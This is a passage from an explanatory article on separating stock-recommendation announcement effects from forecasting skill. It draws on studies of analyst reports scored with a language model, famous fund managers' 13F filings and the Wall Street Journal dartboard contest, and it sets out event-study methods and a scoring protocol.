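Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, looked beyond one-word ratings to the text of about 1.2 million reports written by brokerage ("sell-side") analysts from 2000 to 2023. A language model, LLaMA3-8B, converted each report into 4,096 numbers representing its content. Lv then fitted a simpler statistical model to earlier reports to find which patterns in those numbers had preceded high returns over the following 12 months.

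From 2005 to 2023, buying the stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short those with the lowest earned an average of 1.04% a month, with an alpha of 0.68% a month. Passages about a company's strategy and prospects made up 15% of the text but contributed 41% of the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility. The much longer passages of financial analysis contributed about 16%. Lv suggests that the market takes in standard financial data so quickly that little in it could predict later returns.

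A language model may have learned from its training text which companies later did well. Lv therefore repeated the test with four models, using only the period after each model's training data ended, and found even higher returns, of 1.76% to 5.28% a month. That period was about five years for the oldest models but less than a year for the newest, whose training data ended in March 2023.

These results support the claim that analysts have valuable information, but they give less support to the claim that the first price change measures it. Most of the predictive power came from reports that were pessimistic about the near future but optimistic about the long run. Such reports often accompanied a downgrade and a falling share price, and the stocks then did well over the next year. Someone who judged those downgrades by the first few days would have marked many of them correct, although the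 useful part of the report was its optimism about the long run.

### Famous investors and the "Buffett effect"

None of this explains why a well-known person's pick should move a price more than an unknown person's. In *The Buffett Effect*, Smolinski and Saridevi (2026) tested whether fame matters using disclosures that look the same whoever makes them. Large investment managers in the United States must list their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F, due within 45 days of the quarter's end. Investors have long expected a stock's price to rise when it first appears in a filing by Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

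Smolinski and Saridevi matched 24 funds run by famous managers with 24 run by obscure ones, by portfolio size, number of stocks and fund age. They included only funds that pick a limited number of stocks, because a new holding in a computer-run portfolio of thousands of stocks reveals little. They measured each manager's fame by Wikipedia page views and newspaper mentions. Between 2000 and 2025, the 48 funds disclosed 16,920 new holdings and 15,865 complete exits.

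For each group, they compared the cumulative abnormal returns after purchases with those after exits:

premium for fame = (famous purchases − famous exits) − (obscure purchases − obscure exits)

The second bracket removes whatever investors learn from an ordinary stock-picker's filing, so the premium is only the extra effect of a famous name. It can come from larger gains after famous managers buy or larger losses after they sell.

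The premium was 0.25% over the filing day and the next, 0.42% by day 5 and 0.78% by day 20. Chance alone would produce a two-day premium that large about 2.6% of the time. After Smolinski and Saridevi controlled for many differences between the stocks and between the funds, the two-day premium fell to 0.20% and was no longer statistically significant, but the premiums by days 3, 5 and 10 still were.

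### Five managers account for most of it

Among the 24 famous managers, each standard deviation of fame added about 0.37% to the two-day return, but the effect was concentrated in the five most famous (Buffett, Carl Icahn, Michael Burry, Bill Ackman and Nelson Peltz). Their premium was 1.42% over two days and 3.09% by day 20. For the other 19, the two-day premium was 0.09%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

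There are only five famous managers in the comparison, and Icahn is an exception. His disclosures earned almost no premium over two days and a negative one by day 30. Smolinski and Saridevi checked how much the result depends on any one manager by leaving out each in turn. Without Buffett, the two-day premium was still 1.12%. They also tried all 42,504 ways of choosing five managers from the 24, and fewer than 1% produced a two-day gap as large as the real one. The immediate reaction to the most famous managers therefore looks reliable.

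Trading records from 2015 onwards suggest who was reacting. Over the filing day and the next, small investors made about 15% more trades after a purchase by one of the five than after one by an obscure manager. Other trades rose by about 7%. The average trade size hardly changed.

Smolinski and Saridevi conclude that fame brings in more investors but doesn't make each of them more confident. The trade counts support the first part better than the second. A famous name could persuade people to make a small purchase when they would otherwise have bought nothing, which would raise the number of trades and leave their average size unchanged. They acknowledge that records of individual accounts would better distinguish the two possibilities.

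### Attention to information or simple copying?

Smolinski and Saridevi argue that the filings of good stock-pickers contain real information, and that fame directs investors' limited attention to it. If followers instead copy the famous manager without learning anything about the company, the rise is price pressure and should reverse.

One argument for this view is that the premium was larger where information is scarce. For the five most famous managers, it was 2.2% over two days in small companies and 1.1% in large ones, and the gap between stocks that are hard to trade and those that are easy to trade was similar. But copying would produce the same pattern, because an equal amount of buying moves the price of a thinly traded stock further. The number of trades is better evidence, and it didn't rise significantly more in small or thinly traded stocks. The only significant difference was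 that trading rose more in companies that many analysts already covered, where a filing should reveal least. One would expect buying pressure to produce larger price changes without a clearly larger increase in trading.

These managers' sales don't fit the information view very well either. If they know when a stock is cheap, one might expect them to know when it is expensive, yet the stocks they sold did not go on to do badly. This is only mild evidence, because managers also sell for other reasons, such as to raise cash for a better idea. Still, the difference between their purchases and sales resembles the imbalance between buying and selling that Barber and Odean's theory predicts.

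The more important argument is that the gains did not reverse. Smolinski and Saridevi base this conclusion on portfolios that bought each newly disclosed stock after the filing and held it for 21, 63 or 126 trading days. The alpha for the five most famous managers never turned negative. It was 0.098% a day over 21 days, 0.044% over 63 days and 0.014% over 126 days.

However, each of these alphas is an average over the whole holding period, so a large early gain can hide a later loss. Multiplying the daily alpha by the number of days gives a rough idea of the total gain:

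| Whose purchases | 21 days | 63 days | 126 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most famous managers | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| The other 19 famous managers | 0.2% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Obscure managers | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The gain for the five most famous managers shrinks by about a percentage point between the third month and the sixth. The six-month figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the decline could easily be due to chance. These results are too imprecise to establish a reversal or rule one out.

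The second row of the table may be the best evidence for Smolinski and Saridevi's conclusion. The other 19 managers' purchases barely moved prices at first, but after six months they had gained at least as much as the purchases of the five. That is what should happen if investors eventually recognise good picks by either group and fame only makes them do so sooner.

The third row is a problem for this view. If every good stock-picker's filing contains similar information and fame merely publicises it, the obscure managers' purchases should also have gained as the market caught up, but their 1.0% gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The famous managers may pick better stocks, and some of them presumably became famous by doing so.

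### How long the premium lasts

For all 24 famous managers together, the premium dropped from 0.78% on day 20 to 0.49% on day 30, when it was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that it had begun to reverse. If the daily abnormal returns are independent, the standard errors of the two estimates (0.386 and 0.487) imply a standard error for the change between them:

√(0.487² − 0.386²) ≈ 0.30 percentage points

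The premium fell by 0.29 points, about one standard error, so the drop could easily be due to chance. But the lack of a significant reversal doesn't show that the gain lasted. The 95% confidence interval on day 30 runs from about −0.5% to +1.5%, which includes both a complete reversal and a premium almost twice as large as the one on day 20.

For the five most famous managers, the premium was still 2.32% on day 30. This is significant under the ordinary test (p = 0.016) but not under a stricter version of a test designed for small numbers of funds (p = 0.148).

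Smolinski and Saridevi also tried to separate fame from skill by controlling for how each fund's earlier disclosures had performed. Among events with such a record, the two-day premium for the five fell slightly, from 1.48% to 1.24%. The 30-day premium fell from 2.37% to 0.82% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the initial jump depends mainly on fame and that any lasting rise depends more on skill.

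The record used in that test is questionable because it includes past jumps that fame may have caused. When Smolinski and Saridevi measured skill only by what happened after the first few days, the 30-day premium was 1.73% and remained significant. The premium was no longer significant under six of their eight measures of skill, and was still significant or borderline under the other two.

Hindsight may also inflate the famous managers' results. Smolinski and Saridevi chose the managers from a Wikipedia list in May 2026, and an investor whose picks had failed since 2000 would be less likely to appear on it. When they repeated the analysis from 2016 onwards using only page views from before each filing, the premium for the most famous managers was 11% to 22% smaller. But this re-ranked the same 24 people, so it didn't correct for how they were chosen.

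A follower would have earned less than the table suggests, because the table's portfolios start from the closing price on the day of the filing, and investors can't always trade at that price. Waiting one more day halved the first month's alpha for the five most famous managers, to roughly 1% in total before trading costs.

### A purchase is not the same as an opinion

Even if Smolinski and Saridevi are right about fund managers, their conclusion may not apply to newspaper columnists or television hosts. A manager who discloses a new holding has already put the fund's money into it, and the fund will lose money if the stock falls. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, had an average of $128 billion invested in its disclosed portfolio over the period. Commentators can recommend a stock without owning it, and if SEBI's allegations against Sanjiv Bhasin are true, he was selling stocks while he recommended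 them. Investors therefore have good reason to treat a fund manager's purchase as more informative than a commentator's recommendation.

Some of these managers can also make their predictions come true, which a commentator usually can't. Icahn, Ackman and Peltz are known for buying large stakes and pressing companies to change their strategy or management. If shareholders expect them to succeed, the price can rise because the company is likely to become more valuable, not because it was undervalued before. Smolinski and Saridevi partly addressed this by excluding purchases that the funds had already disclosed in the separate filings required for large stakes. With those purchases excluded, the two-day premium for the five managers rose slightly, to 1.52%, so early publicity about large stakes doesn't explain the premium.

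Filings and broadcasts also differ in timing. By the time a 13F filing appears, the purchase may be more than four months old, and the manager may have sold the stock again. If the price still rises, the research behind the purchase may still have been valuable, or investors may have been responding to the manager's name. *Mad Money*'s recommendations reached viewers immediately but did not have to be backed by a purchase, and the price jumps they caused later reversed.

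## How to separate an announcement effect from forecasting skill

A commentator has forecasting skill if the stocks they choose would beat similar stocks even if nobody heard the recommendations. A published record combines this skill with the announcement effect, and the same gain can reflect both. If a stock is 2% underpriced, it might take a year to gain that 2% without publicity, but gain it overnight after a recommendation on television. Seven tests help separate skill from publicity, but none is enough by itself.

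### Start from the first price a follower could pay

The simplest test is to leave the first price jump out when scoring a pick. Suppose a stock's last close before a recommendation is $20.00. It opens the next morning at $20.80, and 50 trading days later it costs $20.40. Similar stocks gain 1.5% over the period, all of it after the open.

from the close: (20.40 − 20.00) ÷ 20.00 − 1.5% = 2.0% − 1.5% = +0.5 points

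from the open: (20.40 − 20.80) ÷ 20.80 − 1.5% = −1.9% − 1.5% = −3.4 points

The same pick is a hit when measured from the close and a clear miss when measured from the open. The stock kept 40 cents of its 80-cent jump, so half of the jump seems to have lasted on a price chart. After subtracting the benchmark, only half a point of the four-point jump remains.

Scoring picks from the open shows what a follower could have earned, but it is too harsh a test of skill because the opening price may already include everything the commentator knew. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the commentator lacks skill. A reliably positive score is better evidence of skill because the initial price jump can't have produced it, although followers who kept buying for several weeks could have.

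The opening price of an attention-grabbing stock also tends to be higher than its prices later that day, because small investors tend to buy such stocks near the open. *Paying Attention* (Berkman, Koch and colleagues, 2012) found this pattern among the 3,000 largest American stocks from 1996 to 2008. Stocks that had moved sharply the day before rose 0.13% overnight on average and lost 0.13% during the trading day. Among volatile stocks that were expensive to trade, had many short sellers and few institutional owners, and had just attracted attention, the average overnight gain was 0.43% and the average daytime loss was 0.45%. If the $20.80 stock lost 0.45% by the close, a follower who waited until then would have paid about $20.71 and trailed the benchmark by 3.0 points instead of 3.4. Whether returns are measured from the open or the first day's close therefore matters much less than whether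 they are measured from one of those prices or from the previous close.

It can be hard to tell when a pick first became public. In the *USA Today* recommendations that Walker and Hatfield studied, brokerage clients usually heard the advice one to three days before the newspaper printed it. Stocks rated "buy" had an average abnormal return of 4.16% on the last trading day before the article appeared and 0.47% on the day it appeared. A scorer who measured returns from the close just before the newspaper came out would have missed most of the announcement effect, although a newspaper reader would have had to start from roughly the same point.

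Longer trading hours further complicate the choice of starting price. The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026) describes a new weekday session on several American exchanges that runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time, before the pre-market session and the regular open at 9:30. Someone who hears a pick in the evening may be able to buy the stock on an exchange that night. But according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expect larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices than in the daytime. A few quick followers might get a good overnight price that a large audience could not, so the regular open is still the fairer starting price for most followers.

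### Subtract the return on similar stocks

The benchmark must start at the same time as the pick's score. Researchers usually build it from stocks similar to the pick in size, ratio of book value to market value (high for "value" stocks) and return over the past year (a measure of momentum). Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, describe two ways to do this. A researcher can use the most similar unrecommended company, or sort all stocks into fifths by each characteristic and average the returns of those in the same fifth as the pick on all three.

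Choosing recent winners can easily look like forecasting skill because of momentum. Of the 388 *Mad Money* picks that Engelberg and colleagues classified by past return, 160 (41%) came from the fifth of stocks with the highest returns over the previous year. A host with no forecasting skill who favored such stocks would tend to beat an index for as long as they kept rising.

A poor benchmark barely distorts an overnight return but can badly distort a one-year return. Kothari and Warner put the average stock's expected return at about 0.05% a day. Suppose a scorer assumes that a stock moves one-for-one with the market when it moves one and a half times as much. The error averages about 0.025% a day, which is trivial next to a 3% jump but adds up to about 6% over 250 trading days.

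In a turbulent market, the same mistake can matter within a day. If the market rises 6%, the mistake creates a false abnormal return of 3%, as large as the average jump after a *Mad Money* pick. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) re-examined a study of politically connected companies during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market moved by more than 6% on several of the relevant days. The original study had found that the connections were worth a lot. The effect disappeared when they used a synthetic control, a portfolio of other stocks weighted so that its past returns match those of the companies being studied. They found that simpler methods still work well over short periods when the events fall on many unrelated dates, as a regular commentator's picks usually do.

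Comparing single stocks with an index causes another problem, because large swings reduce compounded returns. A stock that gains 25% and then loses 25% is down 6.25%, although its average return is zero. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu point out, a diversified portfolio swings less and so loses less in this way. Suppose a randomly chosen stock has the same average daily return as the index, and its return relative to the index has a standard deviation of 25% over the scoring period. With compounding, its chance of finishing ahead is about:

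Φ(−0.25 ÷ 2) = Φ(−0.125) ≈ 45%

A random picker would beat the index slightly less than half the time, so a commentator who beat it half the time would be doing better than random. Comparing each pick with one stock of similar volatility restores the 50% baseline.

### When a run-up before the pick distorts the benchmark

Some researchers estimate a stock's expected return from its own past returns. This goes wrong when commentators recommend stocks that have recently done well, because the good run inflates the estimate. A stock whose returns merely fall back to normal after the pick will then seem to do badly.

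Walker and Hatfield's 18 "strong buy" recommendations show how large the distortion can be. In the 250 trading days after publication, these stocks had a cumulative abnormal return of about −18%, which looks like terrible advice. But Walker and Hatfield had estimated the benchmark from an earlier year in which the stocks beat the market by 0.066% a day. Projecting that run forward raised the expected return by:

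0.066% × 250 = 16.5%

Without it, the loss is about 2%. With the benchmark estimated from the year after the scoring period instead, the loss is about 9%. The same 18 picks therefore look disastrous, poor or nearly average depending on which year the scorer treats as normal.

This error can also look like a reversal. With the expected return 0.066% a day too high, a stock that matched the market for 25 trading days would seem to lose almost 1.7%. Researchers who estimated their benchmarks from before publication had found a partial reversal after the *Wall Street Journal*'s contest picks. Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the "dartboard" column*, estimated theirs from a period after publication and found a similar first jump but no significant reversal. They still couldn't rule out price pressure.

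A later estimation period can also bias the benchmark. If price pressure is still fading during that period, the stock's returns will be unusually low, which makes the benchmark too low and hides part of a real reversal. Matching each pick with unrecommended stocks that had a similar run-up avoids relying on either period.

### Flag picks that coincide with company news

To check whether company news could explain the jumps after *Mad Money* picks, Engelberg and colleagues searched a news database for articles about each company from the day before the recommendation to the day after. They ignored articles about the recommendation. Of the 333 picks they could match with similar stocks, 160 had other news and 173 did not.

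| | Cumulative abnormal return after 1 day | After 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Picks with other news | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Picks without other news | 3.8% | 1.1% |

Averaging all the picks would show a fall from about 2.9% to 1.9%, but would hide that the whole reversal came from the picks without news. This pattern fits the idea that followers' buying caused most of the jump in those picks.

However, the two groups also differ in company size, because large companies get more coverage. Small companies' shares jump further when viewers buy them. Once Engelberg and colleagues allowed for size and a few other characteristics, news made no significant difference to the overnight jump. A fairer comparison would use companies of similar size with and without news.

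Excluding every pick with news can also remove evidence of skill. If a commentator foresees a takeover that the company announces the next morning, the pick falls inside the three-day window and a strict scorer excludes it. Some commentators may also be good at interpreting news that everyone has seen, as Womack's brokerage analysts seem to have been. Flagging these picks and recording whether the news came before or after the recommendation is better than dropping them.

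### Follow the price long enough to see a reversal

A complete reversal suggests that the jump was price pressure, while a partial reversal could mean either that the jump was a mixture of information and pressure or that it was all pressure and hasn't finished fading. Measuring the cumulative abnormal return on several dates helps distinguish these cases. If the price is still falling relative to its benchmark on day 100, the reversal was incomplete on day 50.

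A price jump may last without any new information because of Miller's optimistic owners or because the stock gains a wider group of shareholders. In 1987 the economist Robert C. Merton published a model in which investors buy only stocks they know about. A little-known company has few potential owners, so each has to hold a large stake, and they demand a higher return for bearing so much of the company's particular risk. Publicity brings in more owners, who share the risk and accept a lower return, which raises the price.

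Suppose investors expect a company to pay $2.00 a share every year forever. If they require a return of 10% a year, the share is worth 2.00 ÷ 0.10 = $20.00. If a television mention widens the group of owners and they now require only 9.8%, it is worth 2.00 ÷ 0.098 = $20.41. The price has risen by 2% and there is no reason for it to fall back, although nobody has learned anything about the company's future payments. Later returns should be slightly lower than after an information effect, but no one could detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points a year in a commentator's record.

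The price can stay flat after the jump even if part of the jump came from temporary buying pressure. That pressure might fade and lower the price by one percentage point while slower investors react to real information and raise it by one point.

Waiting several years doesn't solve the problem, because errors in the benchmark keep accumulating. *Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) found that in simulated multi-year studies, tests designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time sometimes gave one more than 30% of the time. A review by the economist Eugene Fama, summarised in CFA Institute's *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance (Digest Summary)* (2000), found that many apparent long-run abnormal returns vanish under a different benchmark or statistical method. A few months is a reasonable compromise for stock picks, since it gives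 price pressure time to fade without making the result depend almost entirely on the benchmark.

### Turn the picks into a portfolio and estimate alpha

Picks made around the same time tend to rise and fall together, so fifty picks in one month provide less evidence than fifty spread over several years. A calendar-time portfolio deals with this by treating the commentator as a fund manager. At the start of each month, the researcher puts equal amounts into every stock recommended during the previous three months, for example, and sells the older ones. This produces one return per month however many picks there were. The researcher then estimates alpha by fitting this equation to all the months:

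R_p − R_f = α + b(R_m − R_f) + s·SMB + h·HML + m·UMD + e

- R_p is the portfolio's return that month, and R_f is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt.
- R_m is the return on the whole market, so R_m − R_f is the reward for holding shares that month.
- SMB ("small minus big") is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones.
- HML ("high minus low") is the return on stocks with a high ratio of book value to market value minus the return on those with a low ratio.
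- UMD ("up minus down") is the return on the past year's winners minus the return on its losers.
- b, s, h and m measure how strongly the portfolio moves with each of these four returns.
- e is the part of the month's return that the equation can't explain, which averages zero.
- α is alpha, the average monthly return left over.

Suppose the market beats the safe investment by 1.5% one month, small companies beat large ones by 1.0%, winners beat losers by 0.5%, and value makes no difference. For a portfolio with b = 1.2, s = 0.8 and m = 0.2, these returns account for:

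1.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.7%

If the portfolio beat the safe investment by 3.0%, the remaining 0.3% is alpha plus that month's luck. You need many months of returns to separate the two.

Alpha includes the announcement effect unless the portfolio buys after the jump. Engelberg and colleagues tested *Mad Money* picks without other news, holding each for 50 trading days. Alpha was 0.9% a month for a portfolio that bought on the day of the recommendation and so received the overnight jump, and −1.1% a month for one that bought a day later. They estimated five coefficients from only 11 monthly returns, so neither figure is precise. But a gap of roughly this size is expected, because a 3.8% jump spread over 50 trading days (about 2.4 months) adds around 1.6% a month. Over 250 trading days it would add only about 0.3% a month, which readers might mistake for modest forecasting skill.

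Calendar-time portfolios also give each month equal weight. If a commentator makes forty excellent picks after a crash and one mediocre pick in each quiet month, the excellent picks count for much less than they should. Kothari and Warner describe a similar objection by the economists Loughran and Ritter, who studied companies that time their share issues to take advantage of high prices. Fama proposed giving more weight to months with more precise estimates. Kothari and Warner did not find either calendar-time portfolios or matching each pick with similar stocks to be clearly better, so a result that holds under both methods is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

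### Compare picks that differ only in publicity

The tests so far rely on estimating what would have happened without the recommendation. An experiment could measure this more directly by varying who chose the stock and whether anyone heard about the pick.

| | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator's picks | Skill and publicity | Skill only |
| Random picks | Publicity only | Neither |

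Existing evidence covers parts of this table. The *Wall Street Journal* printed its experts' picks beside stocks chosen by throwing darts, and the study of famous fund managers compared their filings with those of obscure managers. Neither comparison includes picks that were kept private.

A commentator could test their skill by writing down ten picks each week and giving the list to someone independent, who would choose five at random to publish and keep the other five sealed until the scoring period ended. The difference in first-day returns between the published and sealed picks would measure the announcement effect. The sealed picks' later returns, compared with those of similar stocks, would measure skill. The random choice is essential because a commentator who decided what to publish might save the best ideas for the audience. It also makes the comparison between published and sealed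 picks much less dependent on the benchmark. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu showed that when the companies that experience an event are chosen at random, a simple comparison of average returns works as well as more elaborate methods.

Published random picks are less reliable controls than private picks. Readers may buy an expert's pick more eagerly than a random one, so the difference in returns can include extra price pressure as well as skill. Private picks avoid this problem, but the commentator may still move their prices by mentioning them to friends or trading them heavily.

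### Use the size of the audience and the time of the broadcast

If a price starts to rise within minutes of a broadcast, the recommendation is a much more likely cause than news from that morning. It also suggests that audience size affects the price if the same host's picks jump further on nights with more viewers. Engelberg and colleagues applied both tests, using after-hours prices and viewing figures.

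Both approaches help show that the recommendation moved the price, but not why. A larger audience brings in more buyers, but it also spreads any real information to more people. Audiences may be larger when markets are unusually volatile, or hosts may save their most exciting ideas for popular episodes. Exact times can be misleading if people who know what is coming trade early, as Winans's stockbrokers did.

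Comparing later returns on picks announced to large and small audiences can help separate the effect of information from that of buying pressure. Suppose picks jump 4% on nights with many viewers and 2% on nights with few, and the picks are otherwise similar. If the larger jump reflects information reaching more investors, the picks from the quieter nights should keep rising as the information spreads, and both groups might end near 4%. If the extra two points came from buying pressure, the picks from the busier nights should lose that gain, and both groups might end near 2%. This test requires a lot of data because measuring the difference between two equal groups takes about four times as many picks in total as measuring one group's average with the same precision.

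### How many picks are enough

Suppose a commentator really does beat similar stocks by 2% per pick over 100 trading days. With the daily swings of 2.5% used in earlier examples, individual results will have a standard deviation of 2.5% × √100 = 25%. Researchers commonly want a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real edge (its power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a two-sided test, this means that the true edge has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the average is 25% ÷ √n, where n is the number of independent picks, so:

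n = (2.8 × 25 ÷ 2)² = 35² = 1,225

At one pick a week, detecting a 2% edge would take more than 23 years. An edge half as large would need four times as many picks. Counting hits also takes more picks than measuring returns, because it ignores how far each stock moved. Leaving aside compounding, a 2% edge produces a hit rate of Φ(2 ÷ 25), or about 53%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 1,900 picks.

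The announcement effect is far easier to detect:

| What the scorer measures | Average | Standard deviation | Independent picks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-day jump | 3% | 2.5% | About 6 |
| Loss of part of the jump over 50 days | 2% | 17.7% | About 610 |
| Edge over 100 days | 2% | 25% | About 1,225 |

(The approximation is rough for very small samples.) A commentator's effect on prices can therefore be clear within a week or two, while it can take many years to tell whether they have any skill. Kothari and Warner found a similar contrast for a 10% abnormal return in typical American stocks. Six stocks were enough to detect the return virtually every time if it all occurred on one known day, but 200 stocks gave only a 65% chance if it was spread over six months.

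The number of picks needed also depends on how volatile the commentator's chosen stocks are. Between 1990 and 2002, the daily standard deviation of returns averaged 1.4% for the least volatile tenth of American stocks and 5.3% for all American stocks. If abnormal returns varied by the same amounts, detecting a 2% edge over 100 days would take about 380 picks among the least volatile stocks and about 5,500 among stocks of average volatility.

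All of these figures assume that the picks are independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, ignoring it understates the standard error by a factor of:

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kothari and Warner cite correlations of about 0.02 to 0.03 between the one-year abnormal returns of companies that had the same kind of event. With 100 picks and a correlation of 0.02, the true standard error is 1.73 times the one calculated by assuming the picks are independent, so a result that seems to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is really about 1.4. With 1,225 picks the factor is about 5, and the record is only as informative as 48 independent picks. Adding more picks from the same few months barely helps, but spreading them over several years does, because returns from periods that don't overlap are much less correlated.

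### A short protocol for scoring a commentator

1. Before looking at any returns, decide what counts as a pick, how long to follow it and which benchmark to use. Include every pick, even if the company later went bankrupt or left the exchange.
2. Record when each pick first became public. Write down the last price before publication and the first regular opening price after it. If the pick came out during trading hours, use the price fifteen minutes later as the follower's starting price.
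3. Match each pick with several unrecommended stocks of similar size, book-to-market ratio, past-year return and volatility. Measure their returns over exactly the same period.
4. Report the first jump separately. Then report the follower's abnormal return after 1, 20, 50 and 100 trading days, starting from the price after publication.
5. Flag picks with other company news nearby, and show the results with and without them.
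6. Give the average abnormal return and its margin of error as well as the hit rate. Compare the hit rate with that of randomly chosen matched stocks instead of assuming that chance would give 50%.
7. Once there are several years of picks, estimate alpha with a calendar-time portfolio that buys after the jump.
8. If the commentator is willing, keep a random half of their picks private until the scoring period ends.
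9. If the margin of error includes both zero and a worthwhile edge, describe the commentator's skill as unknown.

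## Would a random stock also rise if published? Experts against darts

In October 1988 the *Wall Street Journal* started Investment Dartboard, a monthly column in which investment professionals competed against people throwing darts. The idea came from the Princeton economist Burton Malkiel, who had claimed in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* that a blindfolded monkey with darts could choose shares as well as the experts. The newspaper ran the contest as light entertainment until 2002. The contest is useful for studying the announcement effect because a stock picked by dart is chosen without any information. If the dart stocks also jumped on publication, that would show that a mention in the newspaper is enough to move a price.

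### How the contest worked

Each month, four professionals each named one stock, usually to buy, and four amateurs threw darts at the stock tables. According to *Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks* (Wall Street Journal, 2002), rounds at first lasted one month. The newspaper lengthened them to six months in 1990, partly because publicity might be helping the experts. It scored every stock from its price at 4 p.m. on the day before publication, so the experts still got credit for any jump their own picks caused. The two best experts in each round came back for another.

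Under the final rules, a stock could qualify with as little as $100,000 of trading a day. Two hundred readers spending $500 each on such a stock in one day could have doubled that day's trading.

The contest comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control create the groups an experiment would need. Both sets of stocks appeared in the same newspaper on the same morning, and one set was picked at random. In the earlier table of published and private picks, the dart stocks are the case of publicity without skill.

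The contest falls short of a real experiment in several ways, one of which is that each side has only four stocks. With the daily swings of 2.5% used in earlier examples, one stock's six-month return has a standard deviation of about 28%, and the gap between the average returns of two independent groups of four has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The Irish Times' *Throw a dart, make a profit* reported that the darts gained 36.4% and the experts lost 3.7% in the round that ended in June 2001. In the round that ended the following March, the experts gained 38% and the darts lost 17.8%.

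Even a dozen stocks may be too few for a reliable comparison. A later Wall Street Journal column described a rematch in which 12 stocks picked by dart beat hedge-fund managers' best ideas by 48 percentage points over a year. Fisher Investments found that the columnists' dart picks from May 2023 ranged from a loss of 97% to a gain of 1,130% a year later. In an equally weighted portfolio of 12 stocks, a single gain of 1,130% adds 94 percentage points to the average return.

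The experts also chose different kinds of stocks from the darts. Malkiel pointed out that they tended to pick riskier ones, which gain more than average in a rising market, and the market rose during most of the contest. *The Wall Street Journal Investment Dartboard*, by Allen and Awang-Damit, summarises Barber and Loeffler's comparison of the two groups. The experts' companies were about the same size as the darts' companies but paid lower dividends and had faster-growing profits, and their stocks moved slightly more with the market. Because the companies were similar in size, size doesn't explain why the experts' stocks jumped further.

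Finally, the two groups did not get equal coverage. The experts, with their names, employers and reputations, were the attraction, and readers knew that nobody had vouched for the dart stocks.

### What the scoreboard measured

Over 142 six-month rounds, the experts' picks gained 10.2% on average, stocks picked by throwing darts 3.5%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, 5.6%. The experts beat the darts in 87 rounds and the Dow in 76. If each side had an even chance in every round, a split at least as uneven as 87 to 55 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 76 to 66 about 45%. The 1% figure overstates the evidence for the experts, because a new round began every month and consecutive rounds overlapped by five months.

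Atkins and Sundali (1997) reached a similar view in *Portfolio managers versus the darts*, written partway through the contest. The experts had beaten the darts by a wide margin, but their lead over five market indices was statistically insignificant. In an earlier paper, *Expertise in investment analysis*, the same two researchers had presented the column as evidence that experts outperform.

The experts beat the darts by 6.7 points, but almost a third of that lead came from the darts trailing the Dow by 2.1 points. A few huge winners also helped the experts. The software company Quarterdeck rose 244% in the first half of 1995, which added about 0.4 points to the experts' average over all 142 rounds. By the autumn of 1998, its shares had fallen from $11.625 to $0.375.

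The contest ignored dividends, which made experts who preferred growing companies look better. If the Dow paid 3% a year and the experts' picks paid 1%, counting dividends would cut the experts' lead over the Dow by one percentage point per six-month round. Dickens and Shelor (2003), in *Pros win! Pros win!… or do they?*, found that the experts' picks still gained more in price than their market risk would predict, although they doubted that such risk adjustments were reliable.

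The starting price matters more. Studies of the column put the average jump on the day of publication at around 3%. For a reader who bought at that day's close, the experts' average gain shrinks to:

1.102 ÷ 1.03 − 1 ≈ 7.0%

That reduces the lead over the Dow from 4.6 points to 1.4, before dividends and trading costs. Whether the jump later faded doesn't change this result, because the reader has paid for it either way. The calculation assumes that picks in the later years of the contest jumped as much as those in the early years, the ones researchers studied.

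### The dart stocks did not jump

In *The Performance of Stocks* (1995), Liang, Ramchander and Sharma tested whether a random stock rises when the newspaper prints its name. They compared 120 expert picks with 120 dart picks from October 1988 to June 1991, reversing the sign of the returns on the few stocks that experts recommended selling. The table shows cumulative abnormal returns from the day of publication onwards.

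| Period | Experts' picks | Dart picks |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 2.87% | −0.34% |
| Two days | 3.66% | −0.26% |
| One week | 2.35% | 0.25% |
| One month | 0.89% | 0.76% |
| Two months | −1.51% | 1.51% |
| Four months | −6.31% | −0.96% |
| Six months | −9.22% | 0.12% |

None of the dart returns is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for their return over the first two days runs from about −0.8% to +0.3%, so if just being mentioned in the column raised prices at all, the average rise was probably no more than a third of a percentage point.

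This is a problem for the simplest version of the buying-pressure view, in which people buy whatever they have just noticed. An expert's endorsement moved the price. Readers of the column presumably noticed some of the dart stocks too, but bought too few, if any, to matter.

The endorsement could have raised prices even if it contained no information, because readers may have trusted experts whose picks were no better than random. In the earlier example, the commentator's random picks still jump 3% because the audience believes they are well researched. To test that possibility, the newspaper would have had to deceive its readers by printing some of the dart stocks under the experts' names.

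### How much of the experts' jump lasted

The next step is to follow the experts' picks after the first two days. Barber and Loeffler, whose 4% jump and partial reversal appeared earlier, studied 95 picks from the first two years. Schuster (2003), in *Fifty-Fifty. Stock Recommendations and Stock Prices*, a survey of 32 studies of media stock tips, gives some further details of their results. Of the 3.53% average gain on the first day, only 1.54 points came during trading hours. The other two points or so were already in the opening price. The stocks then lost 2.08%. Someone who bought at the open would therefore have earned roughly:

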